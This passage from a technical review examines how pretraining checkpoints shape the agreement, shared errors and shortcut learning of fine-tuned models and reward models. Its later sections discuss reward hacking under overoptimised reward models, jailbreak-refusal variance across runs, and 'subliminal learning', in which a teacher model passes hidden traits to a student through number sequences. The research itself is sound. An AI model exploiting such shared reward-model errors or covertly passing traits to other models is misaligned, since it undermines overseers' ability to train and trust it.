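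Sellam and colleagues used their 25 BERT-base checkpoints, the MultiBERTs, to make a similar comparison with more pretraining runs and an unfamiliar test set. They fine-tuned each checkpoint five times on every task and recorded how often two models gave the same answer. Their figures convert directly into variance shares. For a two-way choice, the probability that two independent runs disagree is twice the variance of the answer, so the pretraining share is

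1 − (disagreement within a checkpoint) / (disagreement across checkpoints)

The same formula holds with more than two labels if each label counts as a separate yes-or-no variable.

| Test set | Agreement within a checkpoint | Agreement across checkpoints | Pretraining share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, items that contradict the rules of thumb | 88.3% | 81.9% | 35% |
| MNLI | 93.6% | 90.1% | 35% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 97.1% | 95.6% | 34% |
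| QQP (duplicate questions) | 95.0% | 94.1% | 15% |
| RTE (a small entailment task) | 74.3% | 73.0% | 5% |

Changing the checkpoint lowered agreement by one or two points on most of the ordinary test sets and by 6.4 points on the HANS items, where accuracy varied by nearly 20 points depending on the checkpoint. But pretraining accounts for the same share of disagreement on HANS as on MNLI, the task these models were trained for. Models disagree more on HANS than on MNLI whether or not they share a checkpoint, and by the same proportion in both cases.

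The 35% on MNLI is also well above the 19% that Zhong and colleagues measured for the same size of BERT. Models from different checkpoints disagreed about equally often in the two studies, on 9.9% of items in the MultiBERTs and 10.6% in Zhong and colleagues' study. But fine-tunings of one checkpoint disagreed less often in the MultiBERTs, on 6.4% of items compared with 8.5%. The share therefore depends on how noisy the fine-tuning is as well as on how much the checkpoints differ.

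### The Winogender check

Sellam's group found that the choice of checkpoint mattered much more on Winogender, a set of template sentences about 60 occupations that tests whether a model relies on gender stereotypes to resolve pronouns. They froze each checkpoint and trained five small classifiers on its output. Accuracy barely varied between checkpoints, but the correlation between the classifiers' gender bias for each occupation and actual job statistics ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7.

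Each checkpoint's average came from only five classifiers, so some of this spread could have been due to chance in training them. The researchers therefore pooled all the classifiers and repeatedly drew five at random, ignoring which checkpoint they came from. These random averages had a standard deviation of 0.05, which is the spread to expect if pretraining did not matter. The real checkpoint averages had a standard deviation of 0.11. Even allowing for rounding, these figures imply that the checkpoint accounted for roughly two-thirds of the variance or more. The inherited weights were frozen, so the fine-tuning seed could affect only the small classifier. The checkpoint's share would probably be lower with full fine-tuning.

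The group then trained 25 more classifiers on each of five checkpoints. One checkpoint still stood out, with an average correlation of 0.57, while another had 0.37. The group also pretrained the checkpoints for 50,000 more steps on text with the gendered pronouns swapped at random. This lowered the average correlation over all 25 checkpoints from 0.42 to 0.26, and most of the individual checkpoints improved.

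### A checkpoint as one draw

Before Sellam and colleagues' work, most papers about BERT studied a single checkpoint that Google had released. Sellam and colleagues distinguished this artifact from the training procedure, which could have produced many others. The released checkpoint was not typical of the 25 they trained. It did better than all of them on QQP and worse than all of them on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, though small differences in the training set-up may explain part of this. D'Amour's group likewise concluded that a stress-test result describes one checkpoint and should not be generalized to an architecture or a learning algorithm.

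Sellam's group also proposed the multi-bootstrap, a statistical method that estimates uncertainty by resampling both the checkpoints and the test items. They used it to test whether pretraining from scratch on pronoun-swapped text reduces stereotyping more than adding such text at the end. The average correlation was 0.19 from scratch and 0.26 with the late addition. Resampling both the checkpoints and the occupations used as test items gave p = 0.13, whereas resampling only the checkpoints gave p = 0.005, which looks conclusive.

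These studies gave researchers good reason to treat a checkpoint as one sample from a random process, with its own patterns of behavior that tend to persist in models fine-tuned from it.

### Models that generate text

Reward models usually start from generative models, which predict the next token instead of filling in missing words as BERT does. Pretraining generative models repeatedly costs far more. In the largest such experiment here, Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights (*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, 2024). The standard deviation between runs was below one percentage point on 11 of 13 benchmarks. The exceptions, COPA and HumanEval, have fewer than 200 items each. Three 3-billion-parameter runs in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) were just as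 close, with average benchmark scores of 54.0 to 54.5, but they differed by up to 1.6 points on a grammar test.

As with BERT, average scores can stay stable across pretraining runs while individual answers change. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They found pretraining largely stable, except in two of the ten runs at the largest size, where training loss suddenly spiked and final scores were poor. They also measured how often two runs chose the same answer, using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On two sets of science questions, κ was only about 0.5. If a question has four equally popular answers, a κ of 0.5 means that two runs choose the same one 62.5% of the time.

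Stereotype scores also varied considerably between these runs, but van der Wal and colleagues suspected that the variation came from small, poorly written tests rather than real differences in bias. This is a fair objection to any single stereotype score, though a weaker one to the gap between the two BERT checkpoints on Winogender, which remained significant in a multi-bootstrap test (p = 0.009).

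Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of five of the PolyPythias runs at each model size throughout training. The runs first became more alike as they all learned how common each word is. Between about steps 256 and 2,000, they diverged sharply as they began to use context, even though every run was getting better at predicting text. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. The runs agreed most on frequent words and on grammatical words such as "the". On rare words, they differed more at the end of training than at the start.

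These four studies compared generative models before fine-tuning, so they cannot show how much of the difference survives it. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* used the nested design with 14 fine-tunings per checkpoint, and its F of 125 implies a pretraining share of 90%. The paper also tested whether the starting weights or the data order alone makes a seed good, using models pretrained with all 100 combinations of ten sets of starting weights and ten data orders. Neither was enough. Successful seeds originally scored between 0.30 and 0.41 after fine-tuning, but the best seed's starting weights averaged 0.15 with other data orders, and its data order averaged 0.18 with other starting weights.

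In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) most closely followed the way developers build chat assistants. They started with 75 one-billion-parameter checkpoints, from three pretraining seeds on each of 25 datasets. They gave each checkpoint the same instruction and preference training twice, with different seeds, and compared how often the resulting models refused each request in a common set of harmful requests. Refusal rates correlated at 0.984 between models from the same checkpoint, 0.811 between models from different runs on the same data, and 0.779 when the data differed too. If the first two correlations are read as shares of variance, the particular pretraining run accounts for about 17% of the variance in refusal rates and the later training seed for less than 2%. The remaining 81% is common to runs on the same data.

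In these two studies, the pretraining run matters far more than the fine-tuning seed, the reverse of most of the BERT results. This may be partly because the later training seed in Chang and colleagues' experiment set only the order of the examples. In a reward model, the fine-tuning seed also sets the random initial weights of a new output layer.

Chang's group also repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed. Calculations on GPUs are not perfectly repeatable, so the repeats produced different checkpoints. Models built on them correlated at 0.844 on average, much closer to the figure for a new seed than for a shared checkpoint. The similarity between fine-tuned models therefore comes from starting with the same trained weights, which a developer could not recreate from the seed. It is unknown whether the same proportions hold in much larger models, because the comparison needs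 several complete pretraining runs, and each of the 7-billion-parameter runs took about 15,000 GPU-hours.

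## Why fine-tuned models stay close to their checkpoint

The simplest explanation for why models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint are similar is that fine-tuning changes the weights too little to undo what the models learned in pretraining. Researchers have tested this by measuring how much fine-tuning changes a network and how much two fine-tuned copies differ, first in image models and later in language models.

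### Distances between fine-tuned copies

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) trained ResNet-50 networks on four datasets of 50,000 images each, starting some from weights pretrained on ImageNet and others from random weights. They then measured the Euclidean distance between the networks' weight vectors.

| Training images | Between two fine-tuned copies | From a fine-tuned copy to the checkpoint | Between two copies trained from scratch |
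|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 193 | 165 | 815 |
| Clip art | 178 | 157 | 822 |
| Quick line drawings | 219 | 195 | 777 |
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 237 | 255 |

On photographs, clip art and drawings, the fine-tuned copies ended up about a quarter as far apart as the copies trained from scratch. On X-rays, the difference was much smaller. Liu, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations*, had also found that distance depends on the task. Their ImageNet network moved about three times as far when fine-tuned to tell car models apart as when fine-tuned on common objects, after adjusting for dataset size.

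The distances also show that two copies move partly in the same direction. If both copies move a distance m from the checkpoint and the angle between their movements is φ, the distance d between them satisfies

d² = 2m²(1 − cos φ)

Unrelated movements in a space with millions of dimensions are almost at right angles. If the clip-art copies had moved from the checkpoint in unrelated directions, they would be about 222 apart. They are 178 apart, so cos φ, the cosine of the angle between their movements, is about 0.36. For the X-ray copies it is about 0.64. Fine-tuned copies therefore share part of the change that fine-tuning makes, as well as their starting weights.

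Neyshabur's group compared the networks' internal features with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that are identical except for rotation and scale. Networks trained from scratch never scored above 0.05. Two copies of the checkpoint fine-tuned on X-rays scored 0.82 after the first block of layers and 0.16 after the last, so the inherited features are best preserved near the input.

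The paper also reports that fine-tuned copies make similar mistakes, but its counts support this less strongly. For each pair of copies, the table gives the average number of errors per copy and the share of those errors that both copies make. The X-ray figures are totals across five diagnoses.

| Test images | Pair | Errors per copy | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | Both fine-tuned | 3,767 | 84% |
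| Clip art | Both from scratch | 6,175 | 87% |
| X-rays | Both fine-tuned | 31,730 | 79% |
| X-rays | Both from scratch | 32,467 | 75% |

On clip art, the fine-tuned copies disagreed on fewer images only because they made fewer mistakes. The X-ray comparison is fairer because all the copies made about the same number of errors. In that comparison, a common checkpoint raised the fraction of shared errors by four percentage points, and a fine-tuned copy and one trained from scratch shared 74% of their errors. These figures come from a single pair of each kind. They suggest that most shared errors on familiar images come from the data and the architecture, and that the checkpoint adds a little.

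### Loss basins

Two networks can be close together and still be separated by weights that work badly. To check, researchers mix the two sets of weights in varying proportions:

θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, for α between 0 and 1

and measure the loss of each mixture. A loss barrier is a stretch of this line where the loss rises above what one would expect from averaging the losses at the two ends. Two networks with no barrier between them are linearly connected, and a region of weights that are all connected in this way is a loss basin.

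Neyshabur and colleagues found no barrier between copies fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, and some mixtures did slightly better than either copy. Copies trained from scratch had clear barriers between them, even if they had started from identical random weights. In these experiments, then, a shared starting point kept networks in one basin only if the starting weights were already trained. The group also mixed a network fine-tuned on clip art with one fine-tuned on photographs, and performance again rose at intermediate mixtures.

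Two networks in the same basin can still behave differently, because the basin is defined by the loss on particular test data. D'Amour's F* shows how much networks with the same loss on that data can differ on other inputs. A formula for a network's output on those inputs is more informative than knowing which basin the network is in.

### A linear approximation

If fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, the output changes almost in proportion. Let θ₀ be the weights at the start of fine-tuning, including the new output layer, and let f₀(x) be the network's output for input x at that point. To first order,

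f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + g(x) · (θ − θ₀)

where the gradient g(x) lists how fast the output for x changes as each weight changes. The kernel is the dot product of two gradients:

k(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′)

The kernel k(x, x′) measures how much training on x′ affects the output for x. With squared loss, a gradient step on x′ with target y′ changes the output for x by −η(f(x′) − y′)k(x, x′), where η is the learning rate multiplied by the factor of 2 from the loss gradient.

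Every step moves the weights along the gradients of training examples. After any number of steps, the total change is therefore a weighted sum of those gradients, θ − θ₀ = Σᵢ aᵢ g(xᵢ). Write X for the training inputs, y for their targets, k(x, X) for the row of kernel values between x and each training input, and K for the table of kernel values among the training inputs. Then

f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x, X)a

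Training to convergence makes the network fit every target, so f₀(X) + Ka = y and a = K⁻¹(y − f₀(X)). (This requires K to be invertible, which is plausible when a network has far more weights than examples.) Substituting a gives

f(x) = k(x, X)K⁻¹y + [f₀(x) − k(x, X)K⁻¹f₀(X)]

The expression before the bracket extrapolates from the training targets and, for a given kernel, is the same in every run. The bracket is what remains of the network's initial output, and it contains all the randomness from the new output layer.

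In a reward model, the initial output is w₀ · h(x), where w₀ is the random output layer and h(x) the final token's vector. Let bᵢ(x) be the entries of k(x, X)K⁻¹, one for each training example. The bracket becomes

w₀ · (h(x) − Σᵢ bᵢ(x)h(xᵢ))

If the entries of w₀ are independent with mean zero and standard deviation s, the bracket has mean zero and a standard deviation of s times the length of the vector in parentheses. That vector is the part of h(x) that the weighted training vectors don't reproduce. Runs agree on inputs where this part is zero and disagree more as it gets larger.

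Suppose a reward model has two features, which measure a response's length and amount of formatting relative to the average, and only the output layer is trained. The single training response has features (2, 1) and a target score of 1. A response with features (4, 2) has twice the training response's features, so every run scores it 2. If the extra length and formatting are padding and the response should score 0, every run overrates it by 2 points. A short but heavily formatted response with features (−1, 2) is at right angles to the training response, so training never changes its score from the random value set by the initial weights w₀.

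The bracket is the run error v from earlier, and the extrapolation contains the true reward, the common error and the checkpoint error. Agreement between runs shows that the training data and the kernel determine the score, but the score can still be wrong.

### What the approximation leaves out

The kernel is not quite the same in every run. The gradient for the output layer is simply h(x), but the gradient for the inherited weights also depends on w₀, because those weights affect the score only through the output layer. With J(x) for the table of derivatives of h(x) with respect to the inherited weights,

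k(x, x′) = h(x) · h(x′) + w₀ᵀJ(x)J(x′)ᵀw₀

The term with h depends only on the checkpoint, but the term with J varies with the random output layer, so even the extrapolation can differ between runs.

Unlike squared loss, the Bradley–Terry loss also has no minimum for training to reach if the model can rank every training pair correctly. Doubling all the scores then always lowers the loss, so the result depends on when training stops. Part of the argument still holds, because gradient steps on any loss move the weights only along gradients from the training data. In the linear approximation, a score difference that none of those gradients affects therefore keeps its random initial value.

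Finally, in the formula, training ends at the same solution whatever the order of the examples. In Dodge's experiments with BERT, data order mattered about as much as the starting weights. The linear approximation therefore leaves out a good part of the run error.

### Tests on language models

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested how well the approximation describes language models. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 14 classification tasks, mostly with 16 or 64 examples per label. To avoid adding a randomly initialized output layer, they turned each task into a missing-word problem. To classify a film review, for instance, the model might complete "It was" with "great" or "terrible".

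The kernel alone performed about as well as fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks. On SST-2, with 64 examples per label, it reached 89.2% accuracy, compared with 89.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers also checked whether the linearised network reproduced at least half the improvement from real fine-tuning, and whether the kernel stayed roughly constant during training. Eight tasks met all the criteria consistently. MNLI, the task McCoy's 100 BERTs were fine-tuned on, did not, and the kernel reached only 60.4% on it, compared with 68.7% for fine-tuning.

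Their theory helps explain the difference. They proved that, in the limit of very wide networks, fine-tuning becomes linear if the pretrained model can already solve the task when given a suitable prompt, because such a model needs only a small adjustment. The theorem doesn't cover a network with a random output layer, whose first answers are wrong however good the checkpoint is. In the experiments, a new output layer widened the gap between the kernel and real fine-tuning to as much as 16 percentage points on tasks where the gap with a prompt was only 3, even though the researchers first trained the new layer on its own.

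Reward models usually have a randomly initialised output layer and train on tens of thousands of comparisons, so both conditions are less favourable for them. The approximation is still useful for reasoning about why runs agree, but it would be unwise to use it to predict scores. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) reports a check for near-linear behaviour in the much larger LLaMA-3-8B. It also describes recent work that penalises distance from the checkpoint to keep fine-tuning in the range where the approximation holds.

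### Intrinsic dimension and low-rank adaptation

There is another sense in which fine-tuning is a small change. Instead of adjusting every weight, one can pick a random low-dimensional subspace and search only inside it:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here P is a fixed random matrix and z is a short list of d numbers, the only ones that training adjusts. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d that gives nearly the same performance as full training. Malladi's group cites work by Aghajanyan and colleagues, among others, as evidence that language models fine-tuned in such a restricted space perform comparably to fully fine-tuned ones.

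The kernel can explain why fine-tuning works in a small random subspace. In the subspace, the gradient for input x is Pᵀg(x). By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a random projection approximately preserves the dot products among N vectors if d is large enough, and the required d grows only with log N. The restricted model therefore has almost the same kernel as the full model, so training it gives almost the same predictions. This holds for nearly any random subspace, so a low intrinsic dimension doesn't mean that fine-tuned models all lie in the same small region.

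Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Christian's group used for reward models, builds its correction to each inherited matrix W₀ from two thin matrices, A and B:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B, and α sets the size of the correction. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. One of the two thin matrices starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the checkpoint.

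Malladi and colleagues proved that LoRA with a high enough rank leaves the kernel almost unchanged under plain gradient descent. Where the linear approximation holds, reward models trained with LoRA should therefore extrapolate the same way as fully fine-tuned ones and share the same errors. This reasoning doesn't apply where full fine-tuning isn't close to linear, and low ranks may behave differently.

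### Two basins among the 100 BERTs

Neyshabur's image models all ended up in one basin, but Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* that text classifiers may end up in different ones. They mixed the weights of each pair of McCoy's 100 BERTs in steps of a tenth and measured the loss on MNLI. The models fell into two clusters, with low loss barriers within each cluster and high ones between them.

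The 12 models in the smaller cluster averaged 9.6% accuracy on the HANS items where the lexical-overlap rule fails, compared with 30.1% for the larger cluster, though the two clusters had nearly the same MNLI accuracy (83.9% and 84.4%). The 12 models seemed to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. The models in the larger cluster were more sensitive to grammar, which also made them more likely to follow the constituent rule. Juneja's group could therefore tell from MNLI data alone which models were likely to do worst on HANS.

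More training did not generally merge the clusters. In a similar experiment on identifying duplicate questions, models near the boundary drifted towards the larger cluster, but those well inside either cluster moved deeper into it. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, only one of 48 models fell outside the main cluster. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but longer pretraining, had barriers of similar size on MNLI but no clear clusters.

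These results weaken the idea that a checkpoint leads to a single outcome. Juneja and colleagues suggest that it favors a small set of basins, and that the fine-tuning seed determines which one a run reaches. Some of the run error would then jump between a few values, whereas the bracket in the linear formula varies smoothly.

The split doesn't explain the errors that all the models share, because both clusters failed on the passive sentences. Models separated by a loss barrier can therefore make the same mistake.

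A possible reason is that the two clusters still share much of the network. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) took the ten best and ten worst of the 100 BERTs on the swapped-word category and joined the early layers of one model to the late layers of another, with no adjustment. The hybrids lost almost no accuracy on MNLI when the join was in the first three-quarters of the network. When the join came later, hybrids of a good and a bad model became clearly worse, but hybrids of two good or two bad models did not. The runs evidently kept compatible features through most of the network and diverged in the last layers.

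### How a random output layer distorts features

The linear approximation assumes that the gradients, and therefore the features they depend on, stay fixed. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) showed in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* how fine-tuning can damage those features. On ten image datasets, they compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the output layer. Full fine-tuning had higher average accuracy on images similar to the fine-tuning data (85% versus 83%) but lower accuracy on images that differed from it (59% versus 66%).

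One explanation starts with the output layer, which is initialized randomly and makes large errors early in training. Training reduces these errors by changing both the output layer and the inherited features. The features change mainly for inputs like the training data and stay roughly the same for very different inputs. Because the output layer adapts to the changed features, it makes errors on inputs whose features barely changed.

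A small example based on their model shows the effect. Suppose the right answer is x₁ + x₂ and the checkpoint has a single feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1. The model multiplies this feature by an output weight v. The only training example is x = (1, 0), with the answer 1. Linear probing finds v = 1, which gives the right answer for every input.

Full fine-tuning adjusts v and b₁ together until vb₁ = 1. It never changes b₂, because x₂ is zero in the training data. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps v² − b₁² constant, so the end point depends on the initial v:

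| Initial v | Final v | Final b₁ | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.82 |

All three runs fit the training example exactly but disagree on the unfamiliar input (0, 1), where the right answer is 1. If the checkpoint had b₂ = 3 instead of 1, the runs would also share an error. Their outputs for (0, 1) would be 2.36, 3 and 5.45, all too high because every run inherits the wrong b₂, although the size of the error would vary with the seed.

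Kumar's group recommends training the output layer first and then fine-tuning the whole network. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this changed the features 10 to 100 times less and raised accuracy on unfamiliar images by about 10 points. The benefit of preserving the pretrained features depends on how good they are. Ordinary fine-tuning could still beat linear probing, which trains only the output layer, on unfamiliar images when the pretrained features were poorer or the images were very similar to the training set.

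Juneja and colleagues also tried training the output layer first, on BERT, and found that it greatly reduced the barriers between runs. They noted that the resulting models were more alike, so combining them would help less. Training the output layer first appears to reduce run error by keeping models closer to the checkpoint, which does not correct mistakes in the checkpoint's own features.

### Averaging the weights of reward models

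Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) used this closeness in *WARM*. They fine-tuned several reward models from one checkpoint and averaged their weights into a single reward model. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than one of the original models, whereas an ordinary ensemble has to run every member on every response.

Averaging the weights of unrelated networks normally produces a useless network, since mixtures of their weights lie on a loss barrier. The method therefore relies on linear connectivity, which Ramé's group defined in terms of how often a reward model ranks test pairs correctly. For two sets of fine-tuned weights φ₁ and φ₂ and any λ between 0 and 1, they observed

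Acc((1 − λ)φ₁ + λφ₂) ≥ (1 − λ)Acc(φ₁) + λAcc(φ₂)

They confirmed this on test pairs from outside the training distribution. According to the paper, averaging is possible only because shared pretraining limits how far the runs diverge. All runs began with an output layer that the researchers had already trained on its own, as Kumar's group recommends. To make the runs differ, they varied the data order, learning rate and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), and started the runs from different points along a single instruction-tuning run.

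On a summarisation task, a policy trained against the averaged model won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against a single reward model, as judged by a separate preference model. Averaging more reward models, up to ten, also raised the peak score on a control model and delayed the decline that follows overoptimisation. One would expect this delay if averaging removed the errors specific to each training run but left the errors the runs share.

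The linear approximation leads to the same expectation. If all runs start from the same weights, the output is linear in the change to those weights, so averaging the weights gives the same score as averaging the models' scores and reduces only the run error. Ramé and colleagues argue that weight averaging does better than score averaging in one respect, because it keeps the features that recur across runs and weakens each run's memorisation of wrong labels. But a shortcut that every run learned also recurs across runs, so weight averaging would keep it too.

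Weight averaging is also hard to extend to models from separate pretraining runs, because it needs models that share a loss basin. Eisenstein and colleagues note that studies of weight averaging and low-rank ensembles had covered only reward models with the same pretrained checkpoint. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that score averaging reduces reward hacking when the individual reward models are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero. It adds that models fine-tuned from one base model may have correlated errors, which averaging cannot remove. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows, in a more general setting, that estimating the size of these shared errors requires information from outside the ensemble.

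### Subliminal learning

Experiments on subliminal learning, first reported by Cloud and colleagues in 2025, show an effect of shared weights. A language model, the teacher, has some trait, such as a preference for cats, and generates data unrelated to it, usually sequences of numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and separators, then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. After fine-tuning, the student names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

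*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes and repeats a control that uses number sequences the original model generated without the trait. Another comparison gives the student a different base model from the teacher's. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that most attempts to transfer a trait between different base models failed when the data were numbers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) likewise describes a shared base model as a condition of the original effect. The condition is less strict for ordinary text, which can carry a trait between different architectures.

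The linear approximation shows why a shared starting point could matter. Suppose the teacher's weights are θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is a small change that gave it the trait, and the student starts at θ₀. The student takes one gradient step towards the teacher's outputs on some inputs z, using squared loss. To first order, its weights change by

Δ_S = η Σ_z (g(z) · Δ) g(z)

The dot product of the two changes is

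Δ_S · Δ = η Σ_z (g(z) · Δ)² ≥ 0

A sum of squares is never negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. If Δ came from a small gradient step that lowered some loss, then to first order the student's step lowers the same loss or leaves it unchanged. A student that starts from different weights has different gradients, so the products in the sum can be negative.

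This calculation guarantees the direction of the movement but not its size, which could be tiny. It also assumes the teacher acquired its trait through a small change to its weights, whereas most experiments give the teacher a prompt such as "You love cats." *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector.

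Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on number sequences generated by a copy that was prompted to love wolves. Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning, and in 20.8% after fine-tuning with LoRA at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. Removing the system prompt that was present during training cut the rank-32 figure to 12.9%. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

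Full fine-tuning showed no effect, although the calculation above gives reason to expect at least a weak one. This suggests that the low rank matters as much as the shared checkpoint, and that with few directions available, the student can match the teacher's numbers only through changes that also affect its answers about animals. Preference data might give reward models trained with LoRA shared side effects in a similar way, though none of these experiments tested reward models.

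Nief's group also found that the strength of the side effect depended much more on the random seed used to generate the teacher's numbers than on the seed used to train the student. Students fine-tuned from one checkpoint on the same numbers therefore tended to acquire the side effect to a similar degree, even though the numbers contained no reference to the animal.

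## How pretrained features decide which shortcut is learned

Preference data are usually consistent with more than one rule. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) notes that raters often choose longer and better-structured responses, so a reward model can predict many of their choices from length and layout without judging the content. *DynaCF* (2026) also lists confident wording and template-like phrases. Such features are shortcuts, meaning that they predict the labels in training but aren't what the labels are meant to measure.

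A reward model that rewards length and one that rewards quality may both lie close to the checkpoint, so closeness alone doesn't explain why every run would learn to reward length. A more specific explanation, developed since 2020, is that when two features predict the label equally well, fine-tuning relies mostly on the one that the checkpoint represents more strongly or makes easier to read out.

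### Two features that always coincide

Suppose a checkpoint represents two properties of a response, quality q and length l, each equal to 1 or 0. In the training data they always coincide, so every response is either long and good or short and bad. The checkpoint represents quality at scale 1 and length at scale 3, which makes the final token's vector h = (q, 3l). If only the output layer is trainable, with weights w₁ and w₂, the score is

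r = w₁q + 3w₂l

The target is 1 for a long, good response and 0 for a short, bad one. The short, bad response has h = (0, 0) and scores 0 with any weights, so training only has to make w₁ + 3w₂ equal 1. Infinitely many pairs of weights do this, including (1, 0), which rewards only quality, and (0, 1/3), which rewards only length.

Gradient descent on the squared error moves the weights along the training vector (1, 3). If the weights start at zero, they stop at (0.1, 0.3), where the score is 0.1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1. A long, bad response then scores 0.9 and a short, good one scores 0.1. The stronger feature is three times as large as the weaker one but contributes nine times as much to the score, because its weight is also three times as large.

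Real runs start from random weights (a, b). Training can still add only a multiple of (1, 3), so the run ends at

(a, b) + [(1 − a − 3b)/10] · (1, 3)

and the long, bad response scores 0.9 − 0.9a + 0.3b. If a and b are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, this score has a standard deviation of only 0.1 × √(0.9² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.095. The short, good response scores 1 minus the same amount, so a run ranks the two correctly only if the long, bad response scores below 0.5. That is more than four standard deviations from the mean. With normally distributed starting weights, it happens about once in 80,000 runs.

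A third feature, such as emoji, might also have scale 3 but be absent from the training data. Its weight c keeps its random starting value, so a response with emoji and nothing else scores 3c. Across runs, this score has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3, and it is positive in half the runs and negative in the other half. The score for length has the same sign in nearly all runs, although the checkpoint represents the two features equally strongly.

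A second checkpoint, B, might represent quality at scale 3 and length at scale 1. The same training data then produce the opposite ranking.

| Response | True score | Mean score from A | Mean score from B | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, bad | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| Short, good | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.095 |
| Emoji only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

For the long, bad response, checkpoints A and B have a common error of +0.5, and the checkpoint error is +0.4 for A and −0.4 for B. Averaging A and B cancels the checkpoint errors and leaves the two responses tied. The common error remains because nothing in the data separates quality from length.

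Real preference data contain some counterexamples to the shortcut. Suppose a small fraction ε of the training examples are long, bad responses with a target of 0. Only a rule that rewards quality alone then fits all the data, whichever checkpoint the run starts from, but training reaches that rule slowly. It first fits the common examples, much as before, and then reduces the remaining error at a rate proportional to ε. The long, bad response's score has to fall from about 0.9 in checkpoint A and from about 0.1 in checkpoint B. Getting it below 0.05 takes about four times as many steps from A as from B, or four times as many counterexamples if the number of steps is fixed. The outcome therefore depends on both how readily the checkpoint supplies each feature and how often the data contradict the shortcut.

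### Extractability and evidence

McCoy's 100 BERTs usually accepted a hypothesis that swapped the premise's subject and object, even though other researchers had recovered who did what to whom from BERT's activations with more than 90% accuracy. The training data also contained some evidence against the lexical-overlap rule, since about 10% of the MNLI examples that fit it had a label other than "entailment".

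Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that a feature's presence matters less than how easily training can extract it. They measured this with minimum description length (MDL). A classifier learns to detect the feature from successively larger blocks of labelled examples, and before each new block one counts the bits needed to encode its labels, given the classifier's current predictions. A feature that the classifier picks up after a few examples costs few bits. For a target feature t, which always gives the right label, and a shortcut s, the relative extractability of the target is

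MDL(s) / MDL(t)

A value above 1 means that the target is the easier of the two.

The group began with a small network trained from scratch on sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always the presence of the number 2. The easiest target, at 0.29 kilobits, was the presence of the number 1, and the hardest, at 398 kilobits, was that the first and last numbers match. In the initial training data, the shortcut and target always occurred together. The researchers then replaced between 0% and 50% of the examples with counterexamples that had the shortcut but not the target. With the easiest target, the network stopped using the shortcut when counterexamples made up just 0.1% of the data. With the hardest, it kept making errors even when counterexamples were common.

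They repeated the experiment with language models that had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. One target was subject-verb agreement, and one of its shortcuts was that the grammatical sentences were longer. Across 20 pairs of target and shortcut, the researchers recorded the smallest share of counterexamples at which a model performed almost perfectly. The more extractable the target was relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was easier to extract than the shortcut, models used it even if the data contained no counterexamples.

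BERT and T5 could each learn every target almost perfectly when there was no competing shortcut. Testing whether a checkpoint can represent quality would therefore reveal little about whether a reward model will use quality.

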